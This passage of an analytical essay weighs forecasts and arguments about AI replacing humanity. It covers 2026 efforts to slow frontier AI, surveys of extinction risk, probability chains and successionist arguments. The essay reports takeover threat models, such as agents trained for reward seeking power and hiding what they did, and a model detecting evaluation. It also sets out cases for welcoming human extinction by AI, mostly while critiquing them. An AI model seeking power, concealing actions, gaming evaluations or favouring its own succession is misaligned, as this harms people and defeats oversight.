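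Human cloning is also a poor guide to AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a real advantage, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. An AI company can profit from a new model within weeks.

In "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022), the researcher Katja Grace lists cases that fit their explanation less well. For about three decades, for example, American regulators blocked vaccines against group A strep, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The benefit would have been large and fairly quick. But no country feared that a rival would use a strep vaccine to dominate it, so the pressure to develop one was much weaker than it is with AI.

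The incentives behind nuclear weapons were the closest to those behind AI, since a bomb offers an unmatched military advantage. Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint because many countries built them anyway. But only nine countries have them now, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Many countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Inspections and allies' promises of protection helped limit their spread.

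Nuclear restraint is the best evidence that countries can forgo a decisive technology, though it has limits. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bombs, and the great powers kept theirs. Restraint has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but limiting the spread of superintelligence might not be enough, because building it once could do the harm. AI is also harder to forgo because it earns a great deal of money, unlike nuclear weapons.

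Whether governments can control a technology also depends on how easily people can copy it. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the attempt collapsed within five years because the software spread over the internet. A finished AI model is a file and can spread in the same way. But training a leading model takes large data centres full of chips that few companies can make. Governments would therefore find it much easier to control the training of a dangerous model than to recall one after its release.

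### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz prints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

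Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then negotiate with China and other authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the race because they would supply the verification. He thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

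Amodei's rivals mostly agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. But The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also thought the risks were overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told companies they could slow down without anyone's permission.

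Sacks's advice does not address the problem in the table, where a developer that slows down alone gets the worst result. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and test its Astra model. It then released Astra even though the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because about half the time the model detected that it was being tested.

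China rejected the essay too. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China while also calling for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering but also said that all parties should work together on AI.

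These refusals later softened slightly. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But the accord is voluntary, and neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

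On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial concession because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

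The six-week delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the six weeks to postpone dangerous capabilities by a year.

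Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model to help develop better ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. These waits do more, because they recur with each generation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to work out the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones:

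| Median delay to | With a 14-day wait | With a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Researchers would lose little during a wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait, developers would have to hold back each model for almost six months to postpone superintelligence by one year. All these figures come from a single model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm one another. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. He supposes that only six more generations of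 Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous AI. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the training delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that both the old and new dates come from the company. The post still accepts that the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Investors do not seem to have minded. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

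Strict determinists have to explain why a leading company in a close race slowed down at all. They can fairly answer that the slowdown hardly mattered, as one would expect from the race table when a developer acts alone. Nobody has yet tried a binding agreement with inspections, so the claim that one would fail is still a prediction.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint pause of a couple of years to a fairy tale, because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and greed. That is a reason to think the plan is unlikely to succeed,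 but it doesn't show that success is impossible.

### Does believing it make it so?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The race table shows how it could fulfil itself. When both sides fear disaster, each should pace if it gives the other more than a 50% chance of pacing. If each puts that chance at 60%, both pace. If someone then persuades them that technology cannot be stopped, and each lowers its estimate to 40%, both race, even though only their expectations of each other have changed.

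Something like this may be happening in the industry. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among the people who build AI. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. This is one observer's impression, and nobody has measured how common the feeling is or how much it changes what people do. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but if the outcome and its timing were fixed, Mechanize could not bring it about sooner by hiring them.

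Belief does not always have this power. A developer that thinks racing is safe will race whatever it expects its rivals to do, so encouraging words about cooperation would not change its behaviour, and only inspections or penalties might. Confidence can also do harm if it stops people from preparing for a loss of control. A frightening forecast can lead people to prevent what it describes, as the warnings about the ozone layer did. The 1,224 employees who signed the July letter described the same competitive pressure as Barnett and colleagues, but treated it as a reason to ask governments for help.

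## How likely forecasters and researchers think it is

The typical expert or trained forecaster puts the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity well below 50%. A few well-known researchers put it above 80%, and a few put it near zero.

Replacement could still be the most likely single outcome with a probability below 50%, depending on how people divide the alternatives. Suppose someone gives replacement 30%, a merger of people and machines 25%, superintelligence under lasting human control 25%, and no superintelligence 20%. Replacement ranks first. But if the last two are combined as "people stay in charge", that outcome has 45% and replacement ranks second. Surveys usually cover only the bad outcome, so they test the stricter claim that replacement is more likely than not.

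### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents saw one of three questions about disaster, all of which combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers therefore cover both halves of the replacement thesis but don't give a separate probability for each. For the question about future AI advances in general, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents thought the chance was greater than 10%.

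Another version of the question covered the same outcome, but only if caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median rose to 10%. That is inconsistent, because failure of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median, a gap of a few points between two surveys means very little.

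People who build AI are not necessarily experts on where it leads. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of its 111 respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried respondents tended to know the least about these ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them.

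The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about extinction separately. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

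The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for evidence that would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group changed its views much. But over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. This helps the case for the replacement thesis, which sets no date, though the population could fall or people could be miserable without machines replacing them.

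*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey on catastrophe, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked about a disaster, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's estimate depends on how capable AI is in 2030. The chance of such a disaster by 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. In the second case, the median expert gives a disaster of that size from any cause a 15% chance.

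Killing everyone within five years would also count as killing more than a tenth of people, so a forecaster can't consistently give extinction a higher probability than the smaller disaster. The median expert's probability of sudden extinction by AI this century should therefore be at most 10%, even if progress is rapid. This limit doesn't apply to displacement, because people could lose control of the world without a tenth of them dying.

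The same respondents do expect AI to cause serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on the larger question before the event. People who attend an event on existential risk are hardly a representative sample of the public. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, which shifts its meaning towards what would happen by default.

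| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of people, before 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of people, before 2100 | 10% |
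| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment, "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

### Individual estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that this was his personal view, and that he considered the risk from existing models low. His figure covers only extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* ("The warning from a member of OpenAI's leadership"). The same report quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and other dangers but sees no credible way for it to end humanity in the near term.

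When Paul Christiano (2026) joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He gave two main reasons. First, superintelligence might follow within about six months once AI can do all AI research. Second, developers train agents to get as much reward as possible, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, after which "most people could die".

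By November he sounded more alarmed. He said the risk for the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. It is hard to tell how far his estimate had risen, because the phrase is loose and his earlier 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

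The danger Christiano describes is greatest when AI takes over AI research, and a world that got through that period with its machines under control might be much safer afterwards. His argument therefore does not imply a constant risk. If the risk did stay at 10% a year, the cumulative risk would pass one half in the seventh year, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52%.

He gave his highest figure in lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because people will take more care. He defines a takeover as AI systems being in charge on Earth, as humans are now, with nobody able to stop them. This definition covers displacement but does not require deaths, though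 he thinks many people would probably die as well.

Lists of such estimates usually omit the conditions and definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures for "doom" from 11 people, including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from Yudkowsky, over 80% from Hendrycks, 10–25% from Amodei and under 0.01% from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. It also lists 46% for Christiano, but in the 2023 post this figure comes from, it was the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and of a takeover that killed most people at 11%, about a quarter of the listed figure.

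The same list puts Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%. Both figures have some basis, because Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50% but he quoted the lower range to allow for colleagues who disagreed with him.

LeCun's near-zero figure is no better supported than Yampolskiy's near-certainty. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, but a machine that is indifferent to people could endanger them without such a wish. Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past cases from which to calculate the risk, and that any number is somebody's opinion.

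### Multiplying premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided his opinion into six premises, which makes it easier to inspect. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced skills | 65% |
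| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%. The replacement thesis does not depend on the final step, a judgement about how bad the result would be, but leaving it out raises the estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%. A year later, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

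Longer chains bring the total down further. Three premises at 80% each come to about 51%, but five come to

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Each 80% must be the probability that a premise is true given that the earlier ones are. If people judge each premise on its own, the figures don't determine the probability that all five are true, because the premises might tend to be true together. That probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

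Adding routes to the same end has the opposite effect. Suppose there are three independent ways for machines to replace humanity, such as a misaligned superintelligence, gradual loss of influence and a deliberate handover, and each has a 20% chance. People escape only if all three fail to happen, so the chance of replacement is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of long chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, but he won. Someone who had survived the first three stages was plainly a strong candidate, so the chance of surviving the fourth should have been well above 50%. Soares adds that many things must also go right for people to keep control of a superintelligence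 and survive.

Those warnings are fair, but people can also make a list of routes to replacement as long as they like. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Good inspections or a breakthrough in alignment would make several less likely at once, and a reckless race would make several more likely. If the three routes in the example could only happen together, the total chance of replacement would be 20%. If no two could happen together, it would be 60%.

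The two structures also fit different parts of the argument. Every route requires that machines become capable enough to take over most of what people do and that people fail to respond in time. The routes differ only after that. If each shared condition has an 80% chance, and each of the three routes has a 20% chance once both are met, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.49, or about 31%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the routes have in common. Someone who is sure that both conditions will be met would put the overall chance near 49%.

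### What a good record on speed is worth

Forecasts of AI's abilities, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

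Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

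It would be easy to conclude that the groups who were most wrong about speed, and who also give the lowest estimates of extinction, are wrong about extinction too. The 2026 expert survey allows a rough check. Imagine an expert who agrees with its medians, and who used to give rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. Their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

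If Todd's article persuaded them to reverse the 20% and the 80%, the risk would more than double, to 8.4%. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would not exceed 10%.

Carlsmith's estimate follows a similar pattern. If the first two premises are treated as certain, his total rises from 5% to about 10%. For it to reach 50%, the third, fourth and fifth premises would need to average about 81%, but he gave them 40%, 65% and 40%. Those premises are about whether alignment is hard, what misaligned machines do and whether people can correct them, and benchmark scores are weak evidence on all three. Fast progress does affect them indirectly because it leaves less time to find and fix mistakes, as both optimists and pessimists in the 2026 survey said.

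Rapid progress in AI has not yet had large economic effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. A forecaster could therefore have been right about jobs despite being badly wrong about results on the FrontierMath benchmark.

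It is hard to defer to the people who best predicted the speed of AI progress, because their estimates of the risk differ widely. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has put the chance that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Amodei, one of the company leaders who came close on speed, is listed at 10–25%.

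The 2022 tournament tested forecasters more systematically. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give either higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some reason to prefer a survey's median to the view of its most outspoken respondent. But the institute could show this only for questions settled within three years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the end of human control.

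## The view that machines should succeed us

Successionism is the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humanity ends. It is a judgement about what would be good, whereas the replacement thesis is a prediction. People can hold either without the other. Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence would kill everyone and wants nobody to build one. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should make way for artificial beings but does not predict that they will.

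Successionism still matters to the forecast, because people who welcome an outcome may help to cause it. In the risky version of the race between two developers, racing brought a 20% chance of a disaster that cost each of them 10 points, and a developer who expected its rival to pace did better to pace too. Suppose that one developer thinks a world run by machines would be fairly good, and so counts the same disaster as a loss of only *L* points. Racing against a rival that paces then brings it

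4 − 0.2*L*

which beats the 3 points for pacing whenever *L* is below 5. If the rival races, racing is better anyway. So a developer who thinks the disaster is less than half as bad will race whatever its rival does. The rival may fear disaster as much as before, but it now does better to race as well, with −1 point instead of −2.

Nobody has measured how many people in the industry think this way. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a symposium on the subject that she attended in New York in September 2025, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from one of the major AI companies told her that human extinction would be acceptable because AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. That shows the view exists inside the companies, but people who accept an invitation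 to such an event are hardly typical of their colleagues.

Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, suggests that a longing to escape biology helps to explain why people keep building a technology they think could kill everyone. He also reports that the reason they give more often is that an adversary will build it if they don't, which someone can believe while dreading machine rule. Building AI may also make some people successionists. Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the risks of AI are painful to think about, which makes people receptive to ideas that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

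David Shapiro, a writer who used to hold this view, argues in *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor"* (2026) that no investor would pay for humanity's replacement. But investors already pay for research towards superintelligence because they expect to profit from it, so successionists do not need backers who share their belief.

People can want AI to govern without being successionists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends "handoverism", the idea that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve human interests well. Expecting machines to take charge is also different from wanting them to. In Hyperdimensional's essay "silent consensus", Dean Ball of OpenAI uses that phrase for a mostly unspoken expectation in the industry that competition will end human primacy. He does not regard it as a positive vision, and Mowshowitz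 reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it.

### Descendants and torchbearers

Successionism's metaphor of machines as humanity's children comes from Hans Moravec. In a 1987 essay that Wright quotes, he predicted that machines would grow into something "transcending everything we know", and that people could take pride when the machines called themselves our descendants. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thought human genes had "finally outsmarted themselves", and he called the machines "the children of our minds". Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines, so some of the successors he imagined would once have been human.

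The economist Robin Hanson says AI is literally our "descendant". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he defines descendants as later things that resemble an earlier thing because it caused them, and that tend to cause similar things in turn. AI inherits human culture, so it qualifies without any human DNA. Hanson accepts that novels and computer viruses also qualify, so being a descendant is not enough reason to hand anything over to AI. He adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. An AI that displaced our grandchildren would do badly on the test of harm to other descendants.

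Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave his reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
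4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented by AI, will take over. His first step is the determinist's point about competition, which inspections and treaties might weaken. His last step, that power goes to the most intelligent, is also open to doubt. Intelligence gave humans power over other animals, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries, because power also depends on law, loyalty, money and weapons.

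Sutton moves from forecasting to successionism when he says how people should feel about the future he predicts. He divides cosmic history into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things create designed beings. In a talk called *The future of AI*, he says that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step for the universe, "in which case it should be embraced".

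The description before the words "in which case" does not establish the duty that follows them. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, which is also a large and inevitable step in the development of the universe, but nobody has a duty to embrace it. Calling the step progress does not help, because that assumes the later stage is better, which is the point in dispute. If succession were inevitable, telling people not to resist it would not change the outcome.

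Sutton is more moderate in the interview. He says that whether to regard AI systems as offspring or as strangers feels like a choice, and that any change should be voluntary. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, answers that kinship would not be enough to reassure him, since the Nazis were human and few people would be content to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replies that people should not feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first, and that humanity's record is poor. A poor record is a reason to want change, but as Patel says, the kind of change matters.

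Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so much better than humanity that people would prefer it to take over. In Samuel's account, he compares consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it now. He asks why we should not let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have forms of bliss that no human could imagine. He and the writer Robert Wright also discussed succession scenarios to avoid in a conversation for NonZero Newsletter (2026).

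Shapiro objects to Faggella by asking "says who?", since someone has to decide that humanity is inferior, and by what standard. Even if machines were superior, it would not follow that they must take over the cosmos. Faggella's torch image does not show this either, since one torch can light another without going out. He needs a further reason why people could not carry on alongside the machines, such as a shortage of resources.

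The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he does not claim that succession would benefit anyone. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. In Lê's account, Land thinks capitalism will create a superintelligence and bring about human extinction, and that all people can do to help is get out of the way. Land finds this future joyous because he is committed to what Lê calls "an absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2026).

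The objection that machines might not be happier than people does not affect Land's view, because he does not care whether they are. But for the same reason, his view offers little to persuade anyone who does not already value knowledge above every living thing. Effective accelerationism, a more recent movement in the technology industry, is less bleak. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants to speed up AI because he has faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence, and says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

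### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful case for succession. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
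3. So artificial beings could live much better lives than people do, and use resources more efficiently.
4. Resources are finite, so the land and energy that support people cannot also support those better lives.
5. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would give future generations much better lives, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people now alive.
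7. So we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to artificial beings.

Shiller suggests that humanity could die out without force or suicide if each generation were much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether people are obliged to do it.

Most of Shiller's philosophical argument is a defence of the fifth step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people accept that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for later generations, even though a different policy would change who meets and has children, and the people harmed would then never have existed. Shiller argues that if our choices determine who will exist, a duty not to harm future people can only be a duty not to choose a future with lower well-being.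 Because choosing the worse of two futures is the same act as failing to choose the better one, he concludes that a duty not to harm the future brings with it a duty to improve it.

He answers three objections. The first is that some imperfection makes life better. He replies that designers can include the right amount, even gambling problems or bad luck in love. The second is that medicine could perfect people instead. He says it would have to work with bodies that nobody designed to be easy to repair, and that those bodies would still need farmland. The third is that human beings add to the world's diversity. He argues that artificial beings could add more, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities.

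Shiller concedes more in his last reply than he suggests. If a few people could remain with little loss, his argument supports a smaller human population rather than extinction. The fourth step would be weaker still if industry moved into space, where resources are far more plentiful, because the better lives could then begin without ours having to end.

Shiller invites readers who reject the conclusion to treat the argument as a reason to doubt one of its assumptions. He suggests three candidates: that people can create artificial minds and recognise them, that nothing in human value is irreplaceable, and that people owe a good deal to future generations.

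### Musk and the "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk seemed to reject succession in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". He added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a small program that runs when someone turns on a computer. It loads the main system and is then no longer needed. Vox reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

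In April 2025 Musk repeated the prediction but not the hope. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, gives the full wording and some of the reactions. Gary Marcus read the post as a sign that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball took him to mean that people are building a successor species.

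Both readings go further than the post. Musk did not say whether people would still be alive or keep any power, or whether the superintelligence might include people who had merged with it. A bootloader stops running, but it is not necessarily deleted. He may have meant only that if humanity has to be a bootloader, the best way to do it would be to spread intelligence through space. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that he still has concerns about AI safety, and Wright lists him among those who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Still, he once hoped humanity would not have this role, and he now counts it as a success.

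### Whether machines would feel anything

If machines have no experiences, replacing people with them would end everything that Faggella and Shiller value, and nobody would be left to notice. The mistake would also be hard to detect beforehand, because a machine that had learned from human writing could describe joy fluently without feeling any.

Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and argues for this only briefly. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, the right arrangement of them should act as we do, and we would be under pressure to believe that it felt as we do. He grants that this is open to debate, and calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI did not mention consciousness, but an AI without consciousness would preserve that spirit no better than a library does.

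A successionist could reply that certainty is not necessary. Suppose that the resources for one human life worth 60 points could support three artificial lives worth 90 points each if the machines are conscious, and nothing of value if they are not. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, replacement is better on average when

270*p* > 60

that is, when *p* is above about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who simply adds up expected well-being could favour replacement while thinking that the machines are probably not conscious.

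That would be a strange policy, because people can postpone replacement but probably cannot undo it. If waiting a century would settle the question, it would remove the risk of losing everything, and the delay would be very short compared with a future of millions of years.

Adding up well-being also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984, that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living can have a higher total than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. *Eigenism* (2026) warns of a version with digital minds, which could take so few resources to run that their numbers outweighed a billion deeply fulfilled people. Its solution uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group according to what each one adds. For example, if a thousand identical programs together achieve no more than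 one would, each gets a thousandth of the credit, so making more copies doesn't raise the total.

This is a good answer to a plan to fill the world with copies, but a weaker one to Shiller, whose artificial beings would each have better lives than ours and could differ from one another more than people do.

### The claims of living people

Samuel objects that nobody can rank species from a cosmic point of view, because value is always "value to someone", and people are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to Land and to claims about what the universe wants, but it does not defeat Faggella or Shiller, because a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would matter to it. Samuel's point still shows that human lives would not lose their value because better ones became possible, just as a parent who learns that another child would have been happier has no reason to exchange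 the one they have.

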